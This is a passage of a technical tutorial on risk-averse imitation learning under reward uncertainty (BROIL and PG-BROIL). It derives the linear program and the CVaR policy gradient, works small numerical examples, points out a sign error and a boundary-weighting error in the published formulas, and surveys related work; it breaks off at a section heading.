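Suppose the cleaning robot also gives a 20% probability to a hypothesis under which every route returns −100, perhaps because the owner didn't want the room cleaned at all. At α = 0.8, this hypothesis makes up the entire tail. Crossing and the detour then both have a CVaR of −100, so the mosaic no longer affects the CVaR, and the robot crosses at any λ above zero. If it then learns that the owner did want the room cleaned, it switches to the detour at any λ below 0.75. If it learns that the owner didn't, the routes are equally bad. So at λ = 0.5, for example, the robot crosses while it is unsure what the owner wanted,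 even though neither answer would make crossing the better choice.

Raising α doesn't help, because it shrinks the tail and the −100 hypothesis still fills it. Subtracting the return of an owner who took the detour from the robot's return does help, because the unavoidable loss cancels. The tail then consists of the mosaic cases and some cases where the difference is zero. Crossing has a CVaR of −10.8, and the robot takes the detour unless λ is above 0.82.

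## Solving small problems exactly by linear programming

When the state space is finite and the dynamics are known, Brown and colleagues find the best policy for a given λ and α by solving one linear program. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and solvers can find its global optimum in polynomial time. BROIL's objective is nonlinear as written because it contains a tail average. A policy's return is also nonlinear in its action probabilities, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others.

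### Deriving the program

The derivation first replaces the policy with its occupancy $u(s,a)$. A set of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy if it satisfies one flow equation for each state:

$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, u(s',a').$$

The left side is the discounted number of times the agent is in state $s$. The right side adds the probability of starting there, $p_0(s)$, to the discounted arrivals from all states, including $s$. Adding the equations over all states gives a total occupancy of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

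Every policy's occupancy satisfies these equations. Conversely, any non-negative solution is the occupancy of the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{u(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} u(s,a')}.$$

The solver can search over occupancies and normalize the best one at the end because the flow equations have exactly one solution for any fixed set of action probabilities.

Performance under hypothesis $i$ is linear in the occupancy:

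$$\psi_i(u) = \sum_{s,a} r_i(s,a)\, u(s,a) - b_i.$$

For absolute return, $b_i$ is zero. For the margin, it is the demonstrator's return under hypothesis $i$, which the user computes in advance.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the CVaR into a maximum over a threshold σ, and the solver can search for σ and the occupancy together. The only part that is still not linear is the shortfall $(\sigma - \psi_i)_+$, which has a kink at zero. The program replaces it with a new variable $z_i$ that must be at least $\sigma - \psi_i$ and at least zero. Raising $z_i$ lowers the objective, so the solver makes it as small as the two inequalities allow, which is exactly the shortfall. The full program is

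$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\;\; \lambda \sum_i p_i\, \psi_i(u) + (1-\lambda)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_i p_i z_i\right)$$

subject to the flow equations, $z_i \ge \sigma - \psi_i(u)$ for every hypothesis, $u \ge 0$ and $z \ge 0$. The threshold σ may be negative.

Brown and colleagues note that when the margin is used, the program can omit $b_i$ from the mean term but must keep it in the inequalities.

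The normalization formula fails in any state that the chosen policy never visits, because it divides zero by zero. The objective doesn't depend on what the agent does there, but a real robot may end up in such a state if someone moves it. One remedy is to give every state a small starting probability, so that the linear program produces a sensible action for every state.

### Size

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $N$ hypotheses, the program has $SA + N + 1$ variables, $S$ equations and $N$ inequalities, not counting the sign constraints. The last row of the table assumes four actions and 2,000 hypotheses.

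| Problem | States | Actions | Hypotheses | Variables | Equations | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action example | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Machine replacement | 4 | 2 | 2,000 | 2,009 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 60-by-60 grid | 3,600 | 4 | 2,000 | 16,401 | 3,600 | 2,000 |

These counts understate the work, because each inequality contains a hypothesis's reward for every state-action pair. For the grid in the last row, the inequalities have up to 28.8 million coefficients in total. If the reward is linear in a few features, we can use fewer coefficients by adding the policy's feature counts as variables and writing each inequality in terms of them. With two features that indicate a cell's colour, the inequalities and the definitions of the feature counts together need only about 22,000 coefficients.

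### The two-action example as a linear program

In the two-action example, A returns 10 or 0 and B returns 0 or 8 under two equally likely hypotheses, and α = 0.9. The agent acts once, so the only flow equation requires the two occupancies to add up to 1. Each hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, and dividing by $1-\alpha$ multiplies that by ten, so each $z_i$ has a coefficient of 5:

$$\max\;\; \lambda(5u_A + 4u_B) + (1-\lambda)(\sigma - 5z_1 - 5z_2)$$

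$$z_1 \ge \sigma - 10u_A, \qquad z_2 \ge \sigma - 8u_B, \qquad u_A + u_B = 1,$$

with every variable except σ non-negative.

At λ = 0, the earlier solution was to choose A with probability 4/9. Setting $u_A = 4/9$, $u_B = 5/9$, $\sigma = 40/9$ and both shortfalls to zero satisfies every constraint and gives an objective of 40/9, or 4.44. To see that nothing does better, multiply the inequality for $z_1$ by 4/9 and the one for $z_2$ by 5/9, then add them:

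$$\sigma \le \tfrac{40}{9}(u_A + u_B) + \tfrac{4}{9}z_1 + \tfrac{5}{9}z_2.$$

The occupancies add up to 1, and the objective subtracts five times each shortfall, which is more than the right side adds. The objective therefore can't exceed 40/9.

The multipliers 4/9 and 5/9 are the probabilities that the adversary described earlier would assign to the two hypotheses. With these probabilities, A and B have the same expected return. For other values of λ, the mean term gives the first hypothesis a weight of at least λ/2. The adversary can lower that hypothesis's total weight to 4/9 only if λ/2 ≤ 4/9, which gives the same threshold as before, λ = 8/9. Above this threshold, A is better whatever the adversary does, and the solver returns $u_A = 1$.

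Solvers usually report these multipliers with the solution. In a larger problem, dividing them by $1-\lambda$ gives the adversary's probabilities, which show which hypotheses the policy guards against. The optimal policy also has the highest expected return under the reweighted hypotheses, but an ordinary planner given the reweighted reward might not find it. In the example, every mixture of A and B returns 4.44 under the reweighted reward, so an ordinary planner could choose A alone, which has a CVaR of zero.

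### A sign error in the published program

Appendix B of Brown and colleagues' paper rewrites the program as a minimization, the form that many solvers expect. The CVaR term there reads

$$\sigma + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, p^{\mathsf T} z,$$

with a plus sign where there should be a minus. All three versions in the appendix have the same error: one for absolute return and two for the margin. With the plus sign, raising $z$ improves the objective and never violates a constraint, so for any λ below 1 the program is unbounded. In the two-action example at λ = 0, raising $z_1$ to 1,000 would add 5,000 to the supposed CVaR.

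The main text of the paper and the version in the 2020 dissertation of its first author, Brown, both have the correct sign. A plus sign would be right if $z \le 0$, which is the convention that the documentation of mpi-sppy, a software package for optimization over many scenarios, describes for problems that maximize reward. But Appendix B requires $z \ge 0$.

The error is almost certainly only in the printed formula, since an unbounded program could not have produced the published policies. Anyone who writes a solver from the appendix or adapts the released code can test it on the two-action example, where the correct minimization at λ = 0 returns −4.44, the negative of the CVaR.

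### Why value at risk is harder

Optimizing value at risk requires choosing a set of hypotheses to ignore, with a total probability of at most $1-\alpha$. Once the set is chosen, maximizing the lowest return over the remaining hypotheses is another linear program, but there can be too many possible sets to try each one. With 20 equally likely hypotheses and $\alpha = 0.9$, there are 190 ways to choose two to ignore. With 2,000 and $\alpha = 0.95$, there are more than $10^{170}$ ways to choose 100. A solver can often rule out most of these without trying them, but no known method does so quickly on every problem.

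The two-action example shows why gradual improvement can fail to maximize the value at risk. At α = 0.5, the value at risk is the higher of the two returns and the CVaR is the lower. As the probability of choosing A rises from 0 to 1, the value at risk falls from 8 to 4.44, then rises to 10. A gradual search that starts at a probability of 0.2 and accepts only improvements will stop at 0, where the value at risk is 8. The CVaR has a single peak, at a probability of 4/9, so the same search reaches it from any starting point.

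### Why the policy needs no memory

The policies recovered from the program are stationary, so their action probabilities depend only on the current state. An agent with memory could instead alternate between two routes, or toss a coin at the start and follow one route throughout. The occupancy of such a policy still satisfies the same flow equations, so some stationary policy has the same occupancy, the same return under every hypothesis, and therefore the same value under BROIL's objective.

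Memory doesn't help the agent in BROIL's setting because the agent can't learn about the reward while acting. It receives no reward signal, and the dynamics are the same under every reward hypothesis.

The policy may still need to randomize, but only to a limited extent. If λ is below 1 and $T$ hypotheses have performance exactly σ, a corner solution uses one action per visited state plus at most $T-1$ extra actions. In the two-action example, both hypotheses tie at 4.44, so the policy uses one extra action.

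### If the agent could ask

An agent that can ask a question may do better than any policy in the program. Suppose the cleaning robot can ask its owner, for a reward penalty of 1, whether the pattern is a fragile mosaic. It then crosses if the pattern is harmless and takes the detour otherwise. At α = 0.8, this plan has a mean of 8.7 and a CVaR of 7.5. Crossing without asking has a mean of 7 and a CVaR of −5, and taking the detour without asking gives 4 for both. The original program can't represent the plan, because the robot's occupancy now depends on which hypothesis is true.

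The problem stays linear if the robot asks a single question before acting. The program needs a separate set of occupancy variables for each answer, and it scores each hypothesis using the set for the answer the owner would give if that hypothesis were true. If the robot can ask several questions while acting, the program needs a set for each sequence of answers, and ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 sequences. It likewise needs a set for each sequence of observations if the robot learns from what it sees, such as a cracked tile.

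ActiveVaR, an algorithm in Brown's dissertation, chooses questions for the demonstrator by alternating between inference and planning. It starts with the best policy for the most probable reward function and uses the posterior samples to estimate how much that policy might lose from each starting state, compared with optimal behaviour. It then asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the largest 95th-percentile loss, updates the posterior and repeats until the largest such loss falls below a limit set by the user.

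In one gridworld, the agent could not avoid the blue cells from any of the rightmost states, so learning more about blue would not have changed its route there. A method that queries the state where the demonstrator's action is most uncertain selected another state next to blue for its second query, while ActiveVaR selected a state next to yellow. On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than that method or random queries. BROIL could plan with the uncertainty that remains after the last query, which the most-probable-reward policy does not account for.

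### Runtimes

Brown and colleagues used the standard linear-programming solver in the Python library SciPy to solve the program for a 60-by-60 gridworld, which has 3,600 states. This took an average of 119 seconds on a Dell laptop. That time covers only planning, since it assumes the reward distribution is already available.

Brown and colleagues also measured runtimes on larger versions of the machine-replacement problem, averaging over 20 trials. They increased the number of states with 200 hypotheses in one test, and the number of hypotheses with 100 states in the other. They report that instances with thousands of states and thousands of hypotheses are easy to solve. Their released code includes scripts for both tests and for the gridworld. In the machine-replacement problem, however, a machine mostly moves to the next stage of aging or returns to an earlier one, so the flow equations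 are simple. Problems in which each action can lead to many states may take longer.

Brown and colleagues cite a 2015 method by Chow and colleagues that optimizes CVaR in MDPs with a known reward and takes two hours on a gridworld of similar size. BROIL is about 60 times faster, but it solves a different problem. Chow and colleagues' method handles risk from random transitions, so it has to plan for every state combined with every level of risk the agent might still need to guard against. With a single known reward function, BROIL's program reduces to ordinary planning, so the comparison doesn't show that BROIL handles risk from random transitions faster.

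*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* (2023) shows by counterexample that the older method does not always find the optimal policy. The method relies on a decomposition that is valid for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when used to choose one.

### When the dynamics are uncertain too

The flow equations require the true transition probabilities. If these are uncertain as well as the reward, the same policy has a different occupancy under each model of the dynamics. A planner then needs a set of occupancies for each model, and constraints ensuring that they all come from one policy. These constraints multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown state frequencies, so the program is no longer linear.

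Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) studied this version of the problem, in which the reward is known and the posterior is over the dynamics, in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Their objective is the same blend of mean and CVaR, except that λ is the weight on CVaR. They show that finding the best policy is NP-hard for both deterministic and randomized policies. A policy with memory may also do better than a stationary one, because the transitions an agent observes are evidence about which model is true. In their cancer treatment example, the patient's condition gives information about how the patient responds to chemotherapy.

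They offer an exact method for deterministic policies and an approximation for larger problems. The exact method uses a binary variable for each state-action pair to keep the policy the same in every model. Their pest-control problem has 51 states, 5 actions and 100 sampled models, so it needs 25,500 occupancy variables and 255 binary variables. A BROIL problem with the same numbers of states, actions and samples would have 356 variables, all continuous.

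The approximation lets an adversary reweight the sampled models separately in each state. This allows planning state by state, but it can be too pessimistic because the adversary may favour one model in one state and a contradictory model in the next. Lobo and colleagues bound the error, which disappears if a policy's occupancy is the same under every sampled model and the models rank in the same order in every state. BROIL doesn't need this approximation because its exact problem is tractable.

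In a simulation of tumour growth, Lobo and colleagues also planned with 100 sampled models and tested the policies on 50 others. On the planning samples, more weight on CVaR improved the tail and less weight improved the mean. This pattern did not quite hold on the test samples, which they attribute to generalization error. BROIL's reported frontiers may have the same error, so they need the held-out check described earlier.

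Later work still seeks tractable approximations for problems with uncertain dynamics. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) optimizes value at risk over uncertain transition probabilities. Earlier methods protected against every model in a large set, which often made their policies too cautious. The 2024 method instead builds value at risk into each step of the planning calculation, to try to keep the same guarantee with less cautious policies.

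*ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Brown and Petrik, returns to imitation learning, where the reward is unknown. Its method learns from a fixed dataset and avoids estimating the expert's occupancy, because such datasets are often too small for a reliable estimate. BROIL's margin measure depends on a similar estimate, the demonstrator's feature counts.

### Limits on size

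For many tasks, obtaining the posterior will take longer than solving the linear program. On the 60-by-60 grid, the roughly 10,500 MDP solutions counted earlier would take almost three hours at one second each, compared with two minutes for planning.

The number of states is a harder limit. One NeurIPS reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper objected that a large state space requires too many variables, since the program has $SA$ of them, and asked whether the method could use a parametrized policy instead. A robot arm with seven joints, each divided into only 20 positions, has 1.28 billion states before counting speeds or the objects around it. The program needs at least one variable for each state, even if the arm would never visit most of them.

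## Solving continuous problems by policy gradient

PG-BROIL, the method of Javed and colleagues, represents the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a distribution over actions. It therefore does not need a variable for every state, and one network can cover every position of a robot arm. Training uses only recorded runs of the policy, not the transition probabilities. Unlike the linear program, however, PG-BROIL is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

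### Deriving the gradient

Let θ be the policy's parameters. A policy-gradient method runs the policy, then changes θ so that actions that turned out better than usual become more likely. For a single reward hypothesis $r_i$, the gradient of the return is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho(\pi_\theta, r_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the expectation is over trajectories from the current policy. The advantage $A_i(s_t, a_t)$ is how much more return action $a_t$ brings under hypothesis $i$ than the policy's average action in the same state.

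BROIL's objective has two terms. The gradient of expected performance is the probability-weighted sum of the gradients for the individual hypotheses. For the CVaR, Javed and colleagues hold the policy fixed and find the threshold σ* that maximizes the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression. They then hold σ* fixed and differentiate with respect to θ. A hypothesis whose performance $\psi_i$ is above σ* has no shortfall, so a small change in the policy doesn't affect its term. For a hypothesis below σ*, the shortfall shrinks by one unit for every unit that $\psi_i$ rises. This gives

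$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_i p_i\, \mathbf{1}[\psi_i \le \sigma^*]\, \nabla_\theta \psi_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Combining the two terms and collecting everything that multiplies the same action gives one weight per time step:

$$w_t = \sum_i p_i \left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbf{1}[\psi_i \le \sigma^*]\right) A_i(s_t, a_t).$$

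The update is then an ordinary policy gradient with $w_t$ in place of the advantage. For a fixed policy, advantages are linear in the reward, so $w_t$ is the advantage under a weighted sum of the hypothesized rewards. PG-BROIL therefore amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward function that changes after every batch and gives extra weight to the hypotheses under which the current policy does worst. At λ = 1, the weights stay equal to the posterior probabilities, so the agent trains on the mean reward.

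The same formula works for the margin over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient and affects only which hypotheses are in the tail. Javed and colleagues suggest that using the margin may reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Any reduction would have to come from making the set of hypotheses in the tail more stable.

### The algorithm

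Each update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under all $N$ hypotheses and average the scores to estimate $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_N$.
3. Find σ*. The Rockafellar–Uryasev expression consists of straight segments that meet at the $N$ estimates, so it is enough to evaluate it at those $N$ values and keep the best.
4. Compute $w_t$ for every step of every trajectory.
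5. Change θ in the direction of the gradient, then return to step 1 with the new policy.

PG-BROIL needs no more environment data per update than a standard policy gradient. The robot's behaviour doesn't depend on which reward hypothesis is true, so one batch of trajectories is a valid sample for every hypothesis.

The extra computation is modest. In Javed and colleagues' default PPO settings, a batch contains 4,000 environment steps, so 20 hypotheses require 80,000 reward evaluations. If rewards are linear, using feature counts reduces the computation further. Step 4 takes more work because computing advantages usually requires estimating future return under each hypothesis. For linear rewards, a network that predicts the future discounted count of each feature would provide these estimates for any number of hypotheses.

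The printed formula for estimating $\psi_i$ adds up rewards without discounting, while the default PPO settings use γ = 0.99. This mismatch could affect the choice of tail. A penalty 100 steps ahead counts in full when the program picks the tail, but at only 37% of its value when the program computes the first action's advantage. Using the same discount factor in both places removes the mismatch.

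Javed and colleagues use REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, for the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Their other tasks use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch but limits how far the policy can profitably move. Let $h_t$ be the new probability of action $a_t$ divided by its probability when the program collected the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

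$$\min\left(h_t\, w_t,\; \text{clip}(h_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, w_t\right),$$

where clip limits $h_t$ to the given range and ε = 0.2. The only change from standard PPO is that $w_t$ replaces the advantage. Once a good action is 20% more likely than before, making it more likely still brings no further gain. The program computes σ* once per batch, so if the tail changes during those gradient steps, the weights don't reflect it until the next batch.

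### One update in numbers

Suppose there are five equally likely hypotheses, the current policy's returns under them are −8, 2, 3, 7 and 11, and the settings are α = 0.7 and λ = 0.5. The tail is the worst 30% of probability. Step 3 evaluates five candidate thresholds:

| Threshold σ | Expected shortfall | σ − shortfall / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −4.67 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −5 |
| 7 | 4.8 | −9 |
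| 11 | 8.0 | −15.67 |

The best threshold is σ* = 2, and the CVaR is −4.67. Computing the CVaR directly gives the same answer. The worst 30% consists of the hypothesis with return −8, which has probability 0.2, and half the probability of the hypothesis with return 2, so the average is $(0.2 \times (-8) + 0.1 \times 2)/0.3 = -4.67$.

This calculation also gives the exact gradient of the CVaR. The −8 hypothesis should have a weight of 0.2/0.3 = 0.667, and the hypothesis with return 2 should have a weight of 0.1/0.3 = 0.333. The printed formula instead gives both a weight of 0.667. Adding the mean term at λ = 0.5 produces the weights that multiply the advantages:

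| Return | Exact tail weight | Printed tail weight | Exact weight in the update | Printed weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.433 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.333 | 1 | 1.167 |

### The boundary hypothesis counts too much

The two sets of weights differ because the hypothesis with return 2 lies on the boundary of the tail. Only half of its probability belongs to the worst 30%, but the condition $\psi_i \le \sigma^*$ includes all of it.

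A small change to the example confirms that the exact weights are right. If this hypothesis's return drops from 2 to 1.9, the CVaR drops from −4.667 to −4.7, a change of 0.033. A weight of 0.333 gives this change, while the printed weight gives twice as much. The printed formula is wrong because its derivation holds σ* fixed, although σ* equals this hypothesis's return and changes with it.

For any list of hypotheses, the printed tail weights add up to

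$$\kappa = \frac{P(\psi \le \sigma^*)}{1-\alpha}.$$

They should add up to 1, because raising every return by one unit raises the CVaR by one unit. But σ* is a value at risk, so at least 1 − α of the probability lies at or below it, which makes κ at least 1. For a continuous posterior κ is exactly 1. It is usually close to 1 for thousands of equally likely samples, but can be much larger for a short list of reward functions.

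An excess in κ shifts the balance between the mean and the tail. After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, the printed update behaves as if λ were

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)\kappa}.$$

In the five-hypothesis example, a stated λ of 0.5 acts like 0.43, which gives the tail as a whole more influence. But the tail also widens from 30% to 40% of the probability, so the −8 hypothesis's share of the total weight falls from 43% to 37%.

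If the tail contains only the worst hypothesis, widening doesn't offset the extra weight, and the agent is more risk-averse than the user intended. In the earlier two-action example, A returns 10 or 0 and B returns 0 or 8, depending on the hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and α = 0.9, so κ is 5. Under the stated objective, the best policy switches from a mixture to always choosing A at λ = 8/9 (0.889). With the printed weights, it switches at λ = 40/41 (0.976). At λ = 0.95, the printed update favours the mixture, even though the mixture scores 4.44 on the stated objective and always choosing A scores 4.75.

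Several of Javed and colleagues' settings would have the same problem if their code follows the printed formula:

| Experiment | α | κ | Effective λ when the stated λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.95 | 2.86 | 0.26 |
| Crossing uncertain terrain | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| Robot arm, hand-written prior | 0.9 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 or 0.33 |
| Collecting trash | 0.95 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 or 0.33 |
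| Robot arm and Atari Boxing, learned posterior | 0.9 | 1 or 1.5 | 0.5 or 0.4 |

The last three rows have two possible values because the worst hypotheses have a combined probability of exactly 1 − α. With 20 samples and α = 0.95, for example, the lowest and second-lowest returns are equally good thresholds. Rounding error or the search order determines which becomes σ*. If it is the second-lowest, two hypotheses count in full instead of one.

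κ is largest when all the hypotheses tie. If the robot never touches the uncertain terrain during a batch, its return is the same under every hypothesis. All of them then satisfy the condition, and κ is 1/0.04 = 25. If one trajectory clips the terrain, κ falls to 1.25. The tail's total weight can therefore change by a factor of 20 between two nearly identical batches. Many PPO implementations rescale advantages to a standard size within each batch, and doing the same with $w_t$ would cancel this jump. It would not correct the balance between the mean and the tail.

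The correction is to give the boundary hypothesis only the fraction of its weight that fits in the tail:

$$f = \frac{(1-\alpha) - P(\psi < \sigma^*)}{P(\psi = \sigma^*)}.$$

Multiplying the tail weight of every hypothesis at σ* by $f$ makes the weights add up to 1. In the example, $f = (0.3 - 0.2)/0.2 = 0.5$. In code, it is simpler to sort the hypotheses from lowest to highest return and allocate the tail probability of 1 − α in that order. Each hypothesis receives its own probability or whatever is left, whichever is smaller. Dividing these amounts by 1 − α gives the probabilities that the adversary described earlier would choose.

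Replacing $\le$ with $<$ doesn't fix the problem, because if the tail contains only the worst hypothesis, no return is strictly below σ* and the CVaR term disappears from the gradient. The prose in Javed and colleagues' appendix uses the strict inequality in one place, but their code can't have done so for the cart and terrain tasks, because the policies became more cautious as λ fell. The paper doesn't specify whether the code counted the boundary hypothesis in full or in part. Anyone who uses the code can find out by running it on the five returns above and checking whether the tail weights add up to 1 or 1.33. Until then, it is risky to reuse a λ from these experiments in the linear program, which handles the boundary correctly.

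### Instability near λ = 0

On the terrain task, Javed and colleagues found that the policy trained at λ = 0.2 dominated the one trained at λ = 0, meaning it was at least as good on both expected return and CVaR and better on at least one. An exact solver at λ = 0 might return a policy with a lower expected return than necessary, but never one with a lower CVaR than the λ = 0.2 policy. So if the λ = 0.2 policy had the higher CVaR, training at λ = 0 failed to maximize CVaR, which was its only objective.

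Javed and colleagues think the likely cause is the indicator function, which switches a hypothesis's tail weight on or off as its return crosses σ*. The two-action example shows how that can happen. Let $q$ be the probability of choosing A. With the exact weights at λ = 0, the gradient is +10 when $q$ is below 4/9 and −8 when it is above. The best policy is at $q = 4/9$, but the gradient doesn't shrink as $q$ approaches it. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.4, $q$ keeps cycling between 0.38 and 0.54. The printed weights multiply both gradients by five, which makes $q$ swing between 0.1 and 0.9.

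Giving the expected return some weight makes the jump in the gradient smaller. In this example the gradient changes by $18(1-\lambda)$ at the best mixture, so the jump is largest at λ = 0. Reducing the step size during training also helps, since the swings shrink in proportion.

Another difficulty is that each update depends on very few hypotheses. When the tail holds only one, as in the trash-collecting task, the whole update at λ = 0 comes from that hypothesis. In the next batch, the tail may hold a different hypothesis, which may push the policy toward a different action. More posterior samples would reduce this variation between updates.

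The return estimates are also noisy, because a 4,000-step batch contains only 40 episodes of 100 steps each. The program uses these estimates to decide which hypotheses are in the tail, and picking the lowest of several noisy estimates makes the CVaR look worse than it is. If two hypotheses both have a true return of zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate averages −0.56. This bias is the opposite of the optimism that comes from planning with too few posterior samples. Scoring every hypothesis on the same trajectories reduces the bias, because chance events that affect all the returns equally don't change their order.

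These difficulties may not explain the result on the terrain task. The terrain is worth −500 under the worst hypothesis and +5 under the mean reward. At λ = 0.2, the exact weights give a blended value of $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times (-500) = -399$. Both settings therefore train the robot to avoid terrain with a very large penalty, and their ideal policies are probably almost the same. The trained policies may differ mostly because of chance variation between training runs, which large, rare penalties tend to increase.

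Training can also get stuck in local optima, even when the gradients are exact, because returns are linear in the occupancy but not concave in a neural network's parameters. For example, a robot may have learned to cross a patch of dangerous terrain near its middle. Small changes to its path may not shorten its time on the terrain, so the gradient does little to move the path toward a better route around it. PG-BROIL can stop at such a policy, whereas the linear program would find the detour.

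A frontier traced by PG-BROIL can thus contain points that better training would improve. It is worth training several times at each λ from different random starts and scoring the policies on fresh trajectories and held-out posterior samples. If a policy trained at one λ scores higher on a second λ's objective than the policy trained at that second λ, the user can adopt the higher-scoring policy for the second λ.

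### Entropic risk as a smooth alternative

If the on-off switch causes the instability, a risk measure without one should train more smoothly. Javed and colleagues tested this with the entropic risk measure,

$$\text{ERM}_a[X] = -\frac{1}{a} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-aX}\right],$$

where a larger $a$ means more risk aversion. (They call this parameter α, but it isn't a tail level.) ERM replaces CVaR in the blended objective. Its gradient weights the hypotheses by

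$$\frac{p_i\, e^{-a\psi_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-a\psi_j}}.$$

These are softmax weights, which always sum to 1, so no boundary hypothesis can be overcounted. They change smoothly with the returns, approaching the posterior probabilities as $a$ approaches zero and concentrating on the worst hypothesis as $a$ grows. For the five returns in the worked update, $a = 0.1$ gives weights of 0.48, 0.18, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.07, from the lowest return to the highest, whereas the CVaR gradient at α = 0.7 gives zero weight to three of these hypotheses.

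The results were much the same as with CVaR. On the cart task, Javed and colleagues report a similar frontier and similar stability. On the trash-collecting task, the best λ was 0.7 instead of 0.8. Removing the indicator function made little difference, which is evidence against it being the main source of instability. Noisy returns, local optima and the small number of effective hypotheses affect both risk measures.

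On the terrain task, the two objectives did produce different behavior. At λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, the robot trained with ERM crossed the edge of the uncertain terrain, while the one trained with CVaR avoided it entirely. The softmax weights may explain this. If the robot never touches the terrain, its return is the same under every hypothesis, so the weights equal the prior probabilities. The first small amount of contact is therefore valued at its average under the prior, +5 per step. The weights shift towards the −500 hypothesis only as contact increases. With CVaR, the tail consists entirely of that hypothesis after even a little contact.

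ERM's parameter $a$ is also harder to choose, because its effect depends on the units of reward. Javed and colleagues used $a = 0.001$ for the cart and $a = 1$ for trash collection. For the worse of two equally likely hypotheses to get twice the weight of the other, their returns must differ by about 693 units at $a = 0.001$, but only 0.69 units at $a = 1$.

### Newer work on CVaR gradients

Research from 2025 and 2026 has produced more stable CVaR gradients, but mostly for risk from chance, where the tail consists of unlucky trajectories under one known reward function. A standard CVaR policy gradient for that problem keeps only the worst trajectories in each batch. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 5% tail therefore means discarding 95% of the data. It adds that the agent can't learn from its best trajectories, a problem called blindness to success,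 and that the gradient can vanish when the worst trajectories all have the same return, because it weights each trajectory by the difference between its return and the value at risk.

PG-BROIL mostly avoids these faults because its tail consists of reward hypotheses. Every trajectory contributes to the gradient under every hypothesis in the tail, so the agent still learns from successful trajectories. Ties between hypotheses don't make the gradient vanish either, though with the printed weights they make it too large.

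Return Capping keeps all the trajectories but replaces each return $R$ with $\min(R, C)$ for a cap $C$. Mead and colleagues prove that if $C$ equals the value at risk of the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximizes the average capped return also maximizes CVaR. In their experiments, the method consistently outperformed the baselines. Its main benefit, recovering trajectories that would otherwise be discarded, doesn't apply to reward hypotheses because PG-BROIL discards no trajectories. Capping the performance under each hypothesis would give every hypothesis above the cap a zero gradient, as PG-BROIL already does.

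The way they update the cap might carry over, however. The value at risk from a single batch is noisy, so they move $C$ only a fraction of the way towards it after each update. PG-BROIL could smooth σ* in the same way, so that one unusual batch doesn't change which hypotheses count. It could also train σ as another parameter, raising it slightly when less than 1 − α of the probability lies below it and lowering it slightly when more does. In the five-hypothesis example, with the policy held fixed, σ would hover around 2, half the time above it and half below. The boundary hypothesis would then count half the time, which gives the correct average weight of 0.333 without a separate correction.

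Another approach is to start with a risk-neutral objective and gradually increase the risk aversion, which PG-BROIL could do by lowering λ from 1 during training. Mead and colleagues warn that the policy can get stuck at the risk-neutral solution if the risk-averse solution is very different. For example, a robot that has already learned to drive straight across the terrain may no longer try the detours that the risk-averse solution requires.

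In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) add a term to the objective for the average of the quantiles in the tail. CVaR equals this average, so the quantity being maximized doesn't change. An equation for the new term links the quantiles at one state to those at the next, so the agent can learn from every recorded transition. Luo and Delage report substantial improvements over the standard CVaR gradient on tasks where they could verify risk-averse behaviour.

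This method does not carry over directly to BROIL because it relies on chance events unfolding step by step while the agent tracks the reward it has collected so far. In BROIL's problem, the true reward function is fixed before the agent starts, and the agent never observes its rewards. Returns vary across hypotheses because the reward functions differ, rather than from chance events along the way, so there is no corresponding equation for quantiles across hypotheses.

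The closest recent match is *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, which measures risk across a posterior over the parameters of the environment. Its CVaR gradient averages the gradients for the parameter values in the tail. Applied to the five reward hypotheses, this method would give the two lowest a weight of 0.5 each. These weights have the correct sum, unlike those in the printed PG-BROIL formula, but the boundary hypothesis should have a weight of only 0.333. A short list of hypotheses would therefore still need the fractional correction.

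## Reported results on control, navigation and driving tasks

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on six tasks. They wrote the reward distribution by hand for three of them, to see whether the trained policies respond to λ as the objective implies. For the other three, they inferred the distribution from preferences and compared PG-BROIL with five other imitation learning methods.

### Three tasks with hand-written distributions

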